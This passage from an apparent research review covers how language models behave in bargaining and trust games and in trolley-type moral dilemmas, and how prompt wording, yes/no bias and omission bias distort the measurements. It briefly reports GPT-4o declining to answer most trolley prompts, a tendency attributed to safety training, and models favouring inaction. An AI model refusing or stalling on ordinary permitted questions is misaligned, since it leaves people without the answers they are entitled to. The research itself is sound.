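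Araujo and Uhlig used much plainer prompts in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026). They told each of six models that it had between $10 and $10,000 to divide with either a person or another AI model, and that both would get nothing if the other declined. They then asked how much it would offer and why. In other trials, the model advised a human proposer. The average offer across all these conditions was 7.5% for GPT-5 mini, 23% for Gemma 3, 33% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, 44% for Llama 3.3, 62% for Mistral 7B and 68% for Llama 3.2.

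These averages hide large differences between conditions. When playing for itself, the DeepSeek model offered a person about 50% at every stake. It offered another AI about 54% of $10 but only about 6% of $10,000. Llama 3.3 offered around 92% of the money when it played for itself and around 20% when it advised a human, so a company that tested only how it bargains for itself would have learned little about the advice it gives to customers.

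Giving away more than half is hard to explain as either self-interest or fairness. The explanations given with the offers often treated rejection as the main danger, as if the aim were to get a deal on any terms. Mistral, for example, advised a human proposer to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training based on people's ratings of answers. This remains a guess because they did not compare the same models before and after it.

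They also asked for the smallest share that each model would accept as responder. The average minimum was 0.2% for GPT-5 mini, 10% for Llama 3.3, 12% for Gemma 3, 16% for DeepSeek, 36% for Llama 3.2 and 47% for Mistral. People often reject offers below 20%. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* likewise found that GPT, Qwen and Llama would accept smaller shares than human responders would, though DeepSeek would not.

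Araujo and Uhlig combine the results from both roles and calculate that every model gave up a considerable part of the money it could have earned as proposer. They assume that a person rejects any offer below 25% and that an AI opponent has the same minimum as the model itself. The size of the loss depends on these assumptions, but the conclusion hardly depends on them for offers above half.

The models' order of generosity depends at least partly on how the researcher presented the game, so the two studies cannot be combined into a single ranking. GPT-5 mini was the least generous model in the plain version of the ultimatum game, while a larger related model was the most generous in the version that asked for a human response. Some of that gap may come from model size rather than wording.

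### Trusting a program

Li and colleagues had each model play a ten-round trust game against a program that returned a fixed share. They told each model what to aim for, so the results mainly measure how well it pursued that aim.

DeepSeek-R1, told to maximise profit, earned 90% of the highest possible amount when the program playing the trustee returned half. This implies it sent about $70 of the $100 it received over ten rounds. It sent only about $7 when the program returned nothing. In its written reasoning, it considered sending small amounts early to find out whether the trustee would return anything.

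OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini did much worse when told to maximise profit. When the program returned half, they earned two thirds of the possible amount, the same as an investor who sends nothing in all ten rounds. o1-mini also sent nothing, or nearly nothing, to a program that returned everything, and ended with about $100 instead of a possible $300. Its written reasoning included a description of the game as "one-shot" and the textbook conclusion that a selfish trustee will keep the money, even though the prompt gave the number of rounds remaining and the program's average return so far. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, earned more than either of them when the program returned half or all of the money.

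The same o3-mini trusted quite sensibly when told to be helpful. It sent about $94 of its $100 to the program that returned half and about $8 to the one that returned nothing, so it could take the other player's record into account. When told to seek risk, it sent everything in every round to a program that never returned anything. It failed to trust when told to maximise profit, apparently because the words "profit-maximising" led it to a textbook solution that didn't fit the game.

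The newest of these models date from early 2025, and later models may no longer make this mistake. The experiment also used a program as the trustee, so it doesn't measure whether a model would return money entrusted to it.

### Paying into a common pot

Reasoning models also appear to contribute less in public goods games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) as finding that these models free-ride more, keeping their own money while sharing in what others pay in. It also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso of 25 models and 38 games. In that benchmark, cooperation rates differed by a factor of 48 between models, and models defected in the last round of games with a known end.

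Free-riding earns a player the most and is the correct answer to a problem in many economics textbooks, so a model that free-rides isn't necessarily selfish. If the prompt asks for high earnings, the model is following instructions competently. A model that free-rides when the prompt leaves the aim open has in effect assumed that earnings are what matter, which would be more interesting.

Cook and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by comparing the ordinary version of Phi 4 with its two reasoning versions. When the dictator prompt addressed the model directly, the ordinary version gave about 54%, and the reasoning versions gave 36% and 34%. The gap was similar when the model advised the dictator. But when the prompt described the game in the third person and then told the model to play the dictator, all three versions gave around 45%. Reasoning seems to reduce giving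 in only some presentations of the game.

Teo ran a repeated public goods game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Each of four players received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and every token contributed to the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. Contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. In the human data he used for comparison, from St. Gallen in Switzerland, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

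When the largest model was told the other players' average contribution and asked for its own, it contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for every extra token the others contributed, about the same as people who cooperate only if others do. It also contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But when it was told that the final round had come, it nearly always kept contributing as before, whereas people usually cut back.

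Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response suited to the type of game and does not update it as the rounds go by. The make-up of the groups may also explain part of the difference from human players. Human contributions fall partly because cooperative players give less after meeting free-riders. Four copies of one model with the same settings are unlikely to include a committed free-rider, so the others have less reason to reduce their contributions. Mixing different models within a group would show how much of the difference is due to the group's make-up.

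### Estimating a preference from choices

To get from a choice to a preference, economists assume a formula for what the player values and look for the numbers that best reproduce the player's choices. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known formula for fairness in 1999. With two players, it is

*U* = own payoff − *α* × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − *β* × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0).

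Here *α* measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other player, often called envy, and *β* measures how much they dislike having more, often called guilt. If both are zero, the player cares only about their own money.

Take a dictator with $100 who gives *g* dollars. As long as *g* is no more than 50, the dictator is ahead by 100 − 2*g*, so

*U* = (100 − *g*) − *β*(100 − 2*g*) = 100(1 − *β*) + (2*β* − 1)*g*.

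If *β* is below 0.5, every dollar given lowers *U*, so the dictator gives nothing. If *β* is above 0.5, every dollar given raises *U* until the shares are equal. Giving more would cost the dictator money and leave them with less than the recipient, so the best gift is exactly $50. A dictator who splits evenly could therefore have a *β* of 0.51 or 0.9, or could have no feelings about inequality and follow the rule "always give half".

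Now suppose that the experimenter turns each dollar given into four. The dictator ends with 100 − *g* and the recipient with 4*g*, and they are equal at *g* = 20, when each has $80. Up to that point,

*U* = (100 − *g*) − *β*(100 − 5*g*) = 100(1 − *β*) + (5*β* − 1)*g*,

which rises with *g* if *β* is above 0.2. A sufficiently inequality-averse dictator thus gives $20. The player who always gives half gives $50, ending with $50 against the recipient's $200. Someone who wants the total to be as large as possible gives the whole $100, because it becomes $400. A selfish player still gives nothing.

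The multiplier also helps to estimate *β*. A dictator who gives $20 in this version but nothing in the ordinary one has a *β* between 0.2 and 0.5. This version cannot separate every motive, since a rule of "make the final amounts equal" also leads to a gift of $20. But it would reveal the cruder rule of "give half", which is a plausible explanation for models that answer "half" so often.

Envy is easier to estimate from the responder's side of the ultimatum game. A responder offered *s* dollars out of 100 gets *s* − *α*(100 − 2*s*) by accepting and zero by rejecting, so the smallest acceptable offer is 100*α*/(1 + 2*α*). *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that Gemma has an *α* of about 0.454, which means rejecting offers below about $24, and a *β* of about 0.542. In people, *α* is usually the larger of the two. *LLM economicus?* (2024), which fitted the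 formula to 56 versions of the ultimatum game, also found more guilt and less envy in models than in people. Llama 2 13B was an extreme exception on envy, rejecting every offer.

Estimates of *α* and *β* often don't carry over from one experiment to another, so their reversed order is weak evidence about a model's character. A *β* of 0.542 predicts an even split in the dictator game, but Gemma 3 gave nothing in Cook and colleagues' study, which requires a *β* of no more than 0.5. Araujo and Uhlig found that Gemma 3's minimum acceptable offer averaged 12%, which would put its *α* at only 0.15. Differences between versions of the model may explain part of the discrepancy. Another reason is that ultimatum offers can come from fear of rejection as well as from guilt, so an estimate based on them will exaggerate *β* unless it accounts for the proposer's expectations.

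Cook and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the formula to dictator gifts. They assume that a model usually but not always chooses the gift with the highest *U*, so the probability of a gift is proportional to exp(*U*/*λ*), where *λ* measures how random the choices are. Their paper swaps the two Greek letters and reports logarithms; in the usual notation, *β* is about 1.5 for Phi 4, 3.7 for OLMo 2 and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its answers never varied. For people, they cite a meta-analysis whose values convert to about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two parameters. They conclude that nearly all the models are more averse to inequality than people.

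The estimates cannot support that interpretation. In an ordinary dictator game, the formula makes the odds of giving 40% rather than 30% depend only on (2*β* − 1)/*λ*, and the odds of giving 60% rather than 70% depend only on (1 + 2*α*)/*λ*. These two ratios cannot determine all three parameters. For example, a player with *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.75 and *λ* = 0.1 chooses every gift with the same probability as one with *α* = 3.5, *β* = 1.5 and *λ* = 0.4.

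The data are still enough to tell whether *β* is above or below 0.5, but not to determine its exact size. For most of these models it is above 0.5, provided that they have such a preference at all. Taken literally, a *β* of 3.7 describes a dictator who would destroy some of her own money to be less far ahead. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values of 1 or more for this reason. A second version of the game with a multiplier of four would add the ratio (5*β* − 1)/*λ*, and the two ratios together would be enough to work out *β*.

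Researchers can check an estimation method by applying it to players whose preferences they already know. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) sets up such a check by instructing models to put particular weights on money, equality and the environment. Some are instructed to seek inequality. If the method works and the model follows its instructions, the estimated weights should match the assigned ones. A mismatch could mean that the method failed, that the model didn't follow its instructions, or both.

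Researchers can also measure a language model's preferences more directly than a person's. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities is the same one economists use for choices with a random element. An option's score corresponds to its utility, and the temperature sets the amount of noise. If a model picks option A with probability 0.8 and option B with probability 0.2 at temperature 1, their scores differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers can read this difference off an open-weight model without collecting any choices, but for a commercial model they have to estimate it from repeated answers.

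Buchanan and Foster applied the method to risk rather than fairness. Twelve models chose between investments with different average returns and different degrees of uncertainty, and all were risk-averse to varying degrees. A model that preferred A to B and B to C almost always preferred A to C. But moving an option to another place in the list, or adding a third that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. A parameter such as *β* measures the strength of a preference, so an estimate from one list of options may not hold for a slightly different list. It is an open question whether choices about giving also depend on how the options are listed, and researchers could test this with the same method.

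### The same average, a different spread

Many people in the dictator game give either nothing or exactly half, so a model that gave 28% every time would match the human average but behave like very few individual people.

Some models vary their answers so little that there is almost no distribution to compare. In the dictator game of Polachek and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 50% in all 300 replies at each of three stakes, and 20% in all 300 at a fourth. At the fifth stake the average was 35%, and the reported standard error fits an even mixture of 20% and 50%, possibly one for each of the two levels of prior wealth. In the ultimatum game, adding a sentence that told the model to respond as a human removed the remaining variation, although it should have made the answers more like a human sample. The model then offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 replies, across every stake.

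GPT-5.1 was slightly less uniform. When the stake was 20 rupees, its ultimatum offers had a standard deviation of less than 3 percentage points, compared with about 16 for the people in India.

Claude Opus 4.1's average offer of 20% was close to the human average of 19%, but this was because it offered more than people at 200 rupees (37% compared with 17%) and less at 2,000 rupees (8% compared with 14%). At 20 rupees, its answers varied at least as much as people's.

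*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* found that answers from Llama and Qwen varied more than those from the larger models it tested, and it interprets this as variety in the models' preferences. Repeated answers from one model are weak evidence for that interpretation. Human answers vary because people differ, and someone who gives nothing today will probably give little tomorrow. When a model gives nothing in a third of its replies to the same prompt, the variation comes from random sampling.

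Teo used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the whole distributions of human and model contributions in his public goods game. A value of 0.4 means that for some number of tokens, the share of players who contribute that much or less differs by 40 percentage points between people and models. The statistic averaged between 0.40 and 0.52 at every size of Qwen. None of his 360 combinations of model size, temperature, training, numerical precision and framing reproduced the human distribution.

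Raising the temperature spread the answers out, but only around a single peak, whereas human players form several clusters. Teo got closer by pooling answers from differently configured models, which raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. This requires choosing which configurations to include and in what proportions. If those proportions come from the human data, a good match is no evidence that the mixture would predict how people play a new game.

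## How language models answer trolley problems and similar dilemmas

Researchers give language models three main kinds of moral dilemma. Classic sacrificial cases, such as the two trolley problems, test whether a model distinguishes between different ways of causing the same deaths. The Moral Machine, a large set of computer-generated accidents involving a self-driving car, measures how much weight a model gives each of nine characteristics, including age and obeying traffic law. Realistic vignettes, on topics such as assisted dying or whistle-blowing, measure how often a model recommends acting, and researchers can compare its answers with people's answers to the same vignettes.

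### The lever and the footbridge

Most recent models answer the two trolley problems as most people do. Seven of the eight models that Neuman and colleagues tested would pull the lever, and six of those seven would not push a man off the footbridge. Their answers cited objections to intentional killing or to using a person as an instrument. Gemini 2.5 Pro would push him, on the grounds that the numbers were the same in both cases. Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in either one.

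It is unclear how much of this pattern the models derived from the stories themselves. They readily identified the dilemmas and linked them to the philosophical debate, in which the contrast between lever and footbridge is central. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 had already shown the same pattern on dilemmas that psychologists wrote for people.

All eight models also approved of Heinz stealing the drug, but the story strongly favors that answer because the drug is certain to work, the price is exploitative, and Heinz has tried everything else. The models disagreed more about the lifeboat. Four left behind an artist, three left behind an elderly grandmother, and Claude left behind an able-bodied sailor. Claude and Gemini also offered to give up their own places.

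*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 27 trolley problems from a website where millions of people had voted. In the ordinary lever case, 73% of voters and every model pulled the lever. When pulling it meant dying oneself to save five people, only 38% of voters pulled it, but every model still did. A model gives up nothing by making this choice. The prompt also addressed the models as ethics experts, so they may have been stating what would be right, while many voters were probably imagining what they would do.

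Similar overall patterns can also hide disagreement about particular decisions. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) used trolley-type conflicts to study legal decision-making and found that GPT's choices differed markedly from those of human subjects.

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini with GPT-4o and concluded that models that reason before answering are more willing to sacrifice one person. In their prompt, the researchers reminded the model that it knew the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and requested a yes or no along with the number of deaths.

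In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with four OpenAI models and several wordings, collecting 100 answers for each combination of model and wording. One new wording described the scene instead of naming it, and another asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows how often each model answered "yes". Of the four, only o3-mini and o3 are reasoning models.

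| Model | Lever, original | Lever, described | Lever, permissible? | Push, original | Push, described | Push, permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o said "yes" to sacrificing someone 14% of the time and "no" 17% of the time. In the other 69% it refused to answer or gave no clear answer, so the low "yes" rate is weak evidence of a principled refusal to sacrifice anyone. Himmelreich thinks that being asked for advice triggered the model's safety training. The "yes" rate was also unstable, since the same version of the model had said "yes" to the same prompt 30% of the time nine days earlier.

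Reasoning models are not more utilitarian than the others on the lever case, although their answers vary less. On the footbridge case, they approve of pushing more often than GPT-4o does, but how much more depends on the wording. Some of that variation may be legitimate, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o-mini could call pushing permissible and still advise against it without contradiction.

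That charitable reading is doubtful because, in the lever case, GPT-4o-mini kept answering "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no" in the prompt. Its 100% in the table may therefore reflect a bias towards the word "yes" rather than a judgement about the trolley.

### Whom a car should spare

The Moral Machine began as a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. About 2.3 million people made nearly 40 million choices. The accidents vary in the number of potential victims, their age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether they are humans or pets, and passengers or pedestrians. They also vary in whether the pedestrians are crossing legally and whether the car must swerve to spare a group.

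Researchers summarise the choices with the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the change in the chance of being spared when one attribute changes, averaged over all the combinations of the others. For age it is

AMCE = Pr(spared, if young) − Pr(spared, if elderly).

Suppose a model decides 200 cases in which a car must hit either a young group or an elderly one. In 100 of them the young people are crossing legally, and the model spares them 90 times. In the other 100 they are jaywalking, and it spares them 50 times. Altogether, the model spares the young in 140 of 200 cases (70%) and the elderly in 60 (30%), so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. This average doesn't show that the model's preference for the young disappears when they are jaywalking.

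*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports a human AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young. When every accident is a choice between a younger group and an older one, the probabilities of sparing each group add up to 1, so a difference of 0.49 between them means that people spared the younger group about 75% of the time.

A model's nine AMCEs form a profile that can be compared with the human one. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* plots these profiles so that positive values indicate a preference for sparing humans, the young, the law-abiding and the larger group, among others. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, reduces each profile to its distance from the human profile, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared differences across the nine attributes.

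Takemoto tested 75 model configurations, most of them on 10,000 accidents. Larger models came closer to the human profile, with the distance *D* from it falling slowly with the number of parameters *S*, roughly as *D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10). A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates, because their developers don't publish them. Reasoning also brought models closer to the human profile, especially small ones.

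Takemoto treats a smaller distance from the human profile as better moral judgement, which is questionable. The human profile includes a preference for executives over homeless people, so a model that ignored social status would be rated worse for it. The distance also doesn't show which attributes a model differs on. A model that is off by 0.5 on one attribute and exact on the rest is as far from the human profile as one that is off by a sixth on each of the nine.

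A model with no preferences can still be only a moderate distance from the human profile. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, presented older models with 6,500 accident scenarios in ten languages. Three small models had AMCEs near zero, yet they came closer to the human profile than GPT-3.5 and both versions of Llama 3, which did have preferences. Vida and colleagues describe the three as deciding at random. But because the researchers randomised the order of the two options, a model that always answered "1" would also have had AMCEs near zero.

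Llama 3 70B gave the strangest results. It preferred to spare the smaller group, pets over humans, people of low status over those of high status, and passengers over pedestrians. People prefer the opposite in each case. The model may have misread the task. The prompt told it to choose one of two scenarios, and it may have picked the group to save rather than the group to hit, which could make ordinary preferences look reversed. A control case with one person on one side and nobody on the other would help show whether the model had unusual preferences or misread the prompt.

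GPT-3.5 also preferred to spare fewer people in this study, whereas in Takemoto's earlier study it preferred to spare more. The wording of the instruction may also explain this difference. Takemoto asked which case was "better for autonomous driving", while Vida and colleagues deliberately avoided any hint that one answer was better. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, report that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" is enough to change answers.

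The models' preferences also changed with the language of the prompt. GPT-3.5's preference for sparing fewer people was weaker in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in the other languages, and it favoured law-abiding pedestrians much more strongly in Spanish. Contrary to what Vida and colleagues had expected, prompting in a language did not bring out the preferences of its speakers, and grouping the languages by the models' answers failed to reproduce the cultural groups in the human data. A multilingual company therefore can't assume that a model tested in English will make the same choices in Korean, or that its choices in Korean will match what Korean speakers prefer.

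Newer tests focus on groups that the law protects from discrimination. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) ran 50,400 trials on nine models and found biases in all of them. Open models tended to favour marginalised groups, while closed models were more selective about which groups they protected and tended to favour mainstream ones.

### Recommending inaction

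Trolley problems have a design flaw that affects people and models alike. In the standard version, saving more lives requires action, while obeying the rule against killing requires only doing nothing. Someone who leaves the lever alone may therefore be following the rule or may simply be reluctant to intervene. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, discuss attempts to separate these two reasons. Reluctance to intervene can produce omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act worse than an equally harmful failure to act.

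Study 1 in Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, written as realistic vignettes. In nine of these, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, for example over saving water in a drought. In the other 13, the better overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule. The models either advised a person or answered as a participant would.

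In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that they did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Respect for rules therefore cannot fully explain the models' preference for inaction.

In the nine collective-action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but this too may partly reflect a preference for inaction. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job they hate that helps many people. If all the problems had required action, the models might have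 been no more altruistic than people.

In Study 2, Cheung and colleagues gave reworded versions of the dilemmas to the models and to 474 people (490 in their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*). The preference for inaction appeared again, along with a tendency to answer "no" regardless of what "no" meant. Most models therefore reversed their advice when the question was reversed, even though the physical action stayed the same. According to the preprint, GPT-4o was an exception.

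Study 3 gave four models and 491 people everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In an example from 404 Media, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version of the question asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it instead. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent. Switching between the two versions of a question changed the answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the models.

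In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of both biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model before post-training, the chatbot version, and Centaur, which was further trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases, so they conclude that training models to be chatbots probably causes the biases.

The pretrained model alone would be weak evidence for this, because such models often answer questions unreliably, and random answers favour neither "no" nor inaction. Centaur strengthens the case because it also had additional training but did not acquire the biases, so the content of the training seems to matter. However, Centaur learned from human answers, and people don't have the "no" bias, so it is unsurprising that Centaur doesn't either. The comparison also covers only one family of models and doesn't show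 which part of chatbot training is responsible for the biases.

Maier suggested to Dolan that the contradiction might go unnoticed during post-training because a person may rate only one of the answers. Advice to stay on the call and advice to leave it can each sound sensible, so the rater would have to compare the two to see that they conflict.

### How a habit of saying "no" looks like a moral view

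Suppose a researcher asks a model "Should she act?" many times, and the model answers "no" 80% of the time. The researcher reports 20% support for action. A colleague asks the same model "Should she refrain?" and also gets "no" 80% of the time. Here "no" means that she should act, so the colleague reports 80% support for action. Averaged over both questions, support for action is 50%, and the model has no preference.

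Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives formulas that separate the model's view from its habit. Let *p*₊ be the rate at which the model supports acting when "yes" expresses support, and *p*₋ the rate when "no" expresses it. Then

view = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = *p*₊ − *p*₋.

The view and the pull both run from −1 to +1. In the example, *p*₊ is 0.2 and *p*₋ is 0.8, so the view is 0 and the pull is −0.6, a strong pull towards "no". If a model instead says "no" 90% of the time to "Should she act?" and 50% of the time to "Should she refrain?", then *p*₊ is 0.1 and *p*₋ is 0.5, so the view and the pull are both −0.4. This model does lean against acting, but less strongly than the first question alone would suggest.

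A single pair of "no" answers can fairly be read as consistent, because the person in the dilemma may be free to take either course. On that reading, the model doesn't favour either course, so its answers don't support the claim that it opposes action.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions that people had answered, keeping the original wording, options and rating scales to make the comparison direct. Even then, if a model has a habit that people lack, a question that measures people's moral judgement can partly measure that habit in the model.

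A habit of saying "no" is also easy to confuse with omission bias, because in most dilemmas "no" means doing nothing. To tell them apart, researchers need to ask questions in which "no" means that the person should act. A model that prefers inaction will answer "yes" to these questions, while one that prefers the word "no" will still say "no".

### Omission bias on a larger set of dilemmas

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, criticise Cheung and colleagues for using only 13 pairs of moral dilemmas and a few models, and for trying no remedies. They also object that Cheung and colleagues had no explicit method for selecting the dilemmas from studies of people, and that the dilemmas covered only the conflict between consequences and rules.

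The OMIT benchmark starts from 680 ambiguous stories in MoralChoice, a collection that Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023. According to The Decoder, most models in the 2023 study chose the common-sense option in clear cases, such as braking for a pedestrian, but showed no clear preference in ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die. GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 did show clear preferences in the ambiguous cases, and largely agreed with each other.

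Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite each story in two versions. In one story, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering in the road, and a friend knows how to kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver to decide, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether the driver will stop him. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" and then "no", while someone who wants it to live should answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias. They count "yes" both times as action bias.

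To find hard cases, researchers had a language model respond to every story from the standpoint of each of five philosophical positions, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and care ethics. They kept the 218 stories in which at least two positions consistently favoured opposite outcomes, then tested eight models on them without assigning the models a philosophy.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
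|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model said "no" to both less often than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so least often, so it would rank best if judged only on omission bias. But it said "yes" to both in almost a quarter of the stories, which made it less consistent than Llama 3.1 70B.

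The rates are for hard cases. On average, the eight models answered "no" to both about 30% of the time on the selected stories and 17% of the time on a random sample of all the stories. OMIT also has no human participants, so it can't show whether these models prefer inaction more than people do, which was the main claim of Cheung and colleagues.

The new benchmark also can't distinguish omission bias from a habit of saying "no", a problem that Study 2 had addressed. In both versions of each story, "no" means doing nothing. A model that ignored the story and said "no" at random 74% of the time would answer "no" to both questions in about 55% of cases, as Gemma 3 12B did. Two more questions per story would separate the two explanations. One could be "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "no" means that the driver steps in.

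Even a true preference for inaction isn't necessarily an error. In the second version of the deer story, the driver would have to overrule a friend who has already decided to act. Someone could consistently answer "no" to both versions if they think a person should neither order a killing nor prevent a merciful one by someone else. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that acting is morally better.

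Lee and colleagues also tried four changes to the prompt. The model answered "no" to both less often when it reasoned step by step before answering, or first stated a relevant moral principle. It did so more often when it gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, or imagined the opposite version of the story. They suggest that the model's early answers tend to be cautious, and that it defends them in its later reasoning. The first two changes also made the model answer "yes" to both more often, so part of the apparent improvement was a switch to the opposite inconsistency.

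### The word, its position and the verdict

Asking a model opposite questions reveals that it leans towards "no", but not why. It may favour the word "no" itself, favour whichever option the prompt lists last, which is usually "no", or tend to reject whatever the question proposes, however the answer is worded. Huang designed prompts to separate these possibilities and tested ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on them, with various reasoning settings, in 1.35 million trials. The prompts used 20 established dilemmas, some from the work of Cheung and colleagues, and the main analysis covers 18 of them.

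Huang listed "yes" first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the other half, to separate a bias towards a word from a bias towards a position. Swapping the order reverses which word a position bias favours but doesn't affect a word bias. The largest overall bias was that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning when "yes" came first. It scored −0.91 on the scale from −1 to +1, which means it answered "no" almost regardless of the question. Its bias towards the word "no" contributed −0.70, and its bias towards the second option contributed −0.21.

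To separate the model's verdict from its preference for a word, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels A and B, and varied which label meant agreement and which came first. Sonnet 4.5 then showed almost no preference for agreeing or disagreeing. A researcher who had asked only yes-or-no questions might have concluded that the model disapproved, when its answers mainly reflected a preference for one of the two words.

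GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the reverse. Its overall pull on yes-or-no questions was −0.08, hard to distinguish from zero, so it would have passed the usual test with opposite questions. With the neutral labels A and B, it had a pull of +0.42 towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed. The pull remained when Huang replaced these labels with numbers or symbols.

These results show that the bias towards "no" found in 2025 does not apply to all later models. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards "yes", and every model showed some bias in at least one direction. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it used the most reasoning, but reasoning did not reliably remove bias in other models. A correction that assumes models say "no" too often would make some of these models worse.

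Huang also found two ways to measure a model's view without a yes-or-no question. One is to have the model rate how acceptable each course of action is and take the difference between the two ratings. Changing the scale, wording or direction of these ratings shifted the result by only 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to +1. The other is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model record which course it chose. Two judge models from different developers agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both recorded. For a typical model, the decisions correlated with its ratings at 0.87 across the dilemmas.

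## How answers change with wording, format and assigned role

A model may give $5 in one trial of the dictator game and $3 in the next for any of three reasons. If the prompt was the same both times, the difference comes from random sampling. If the researcher changed something irrelevant to the choice, such as a synonym, a punctuation mark or the order of the options, the difference may be prompt sensitivity, which is a measurement defect. If the researcher changed the stakes, the narrator or the model's role, a different answer may be sensible.

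It isn't always obvious whether a change to the prompt should affect the answer. Replacing "asshole" with "at fault" can change the question, because somebody can be at fault for an honest mistake without being an asshole. The effect of random sampling is easier to isolate, because the researcher can send the same prompt repeatedly and count how often the answer changes.

### Rewording the dictator game

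Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models, mostly small or older ones such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They tried eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units, changing one of these at a time and keeping the other two at their defaults. The units included different ways of writing a currency, as well as litres of water and kilograms of rice.

The models usually split the money evenly. When they didn't, they mostly gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of it. Qwen kept the larger share more often than the others did.

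The models differed more in how consistent they were. DeepSeek and Claude rarely moved from an even split, while Gemini and Grok varied a great deal, as did Mixtral to some extent. Gemini's answers changed with small rewordings of the task. It also gave a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. That could be a response to the stakes, though an odd one. But Gemini also gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", which the stakes can't explain because both names refer to the same currency.

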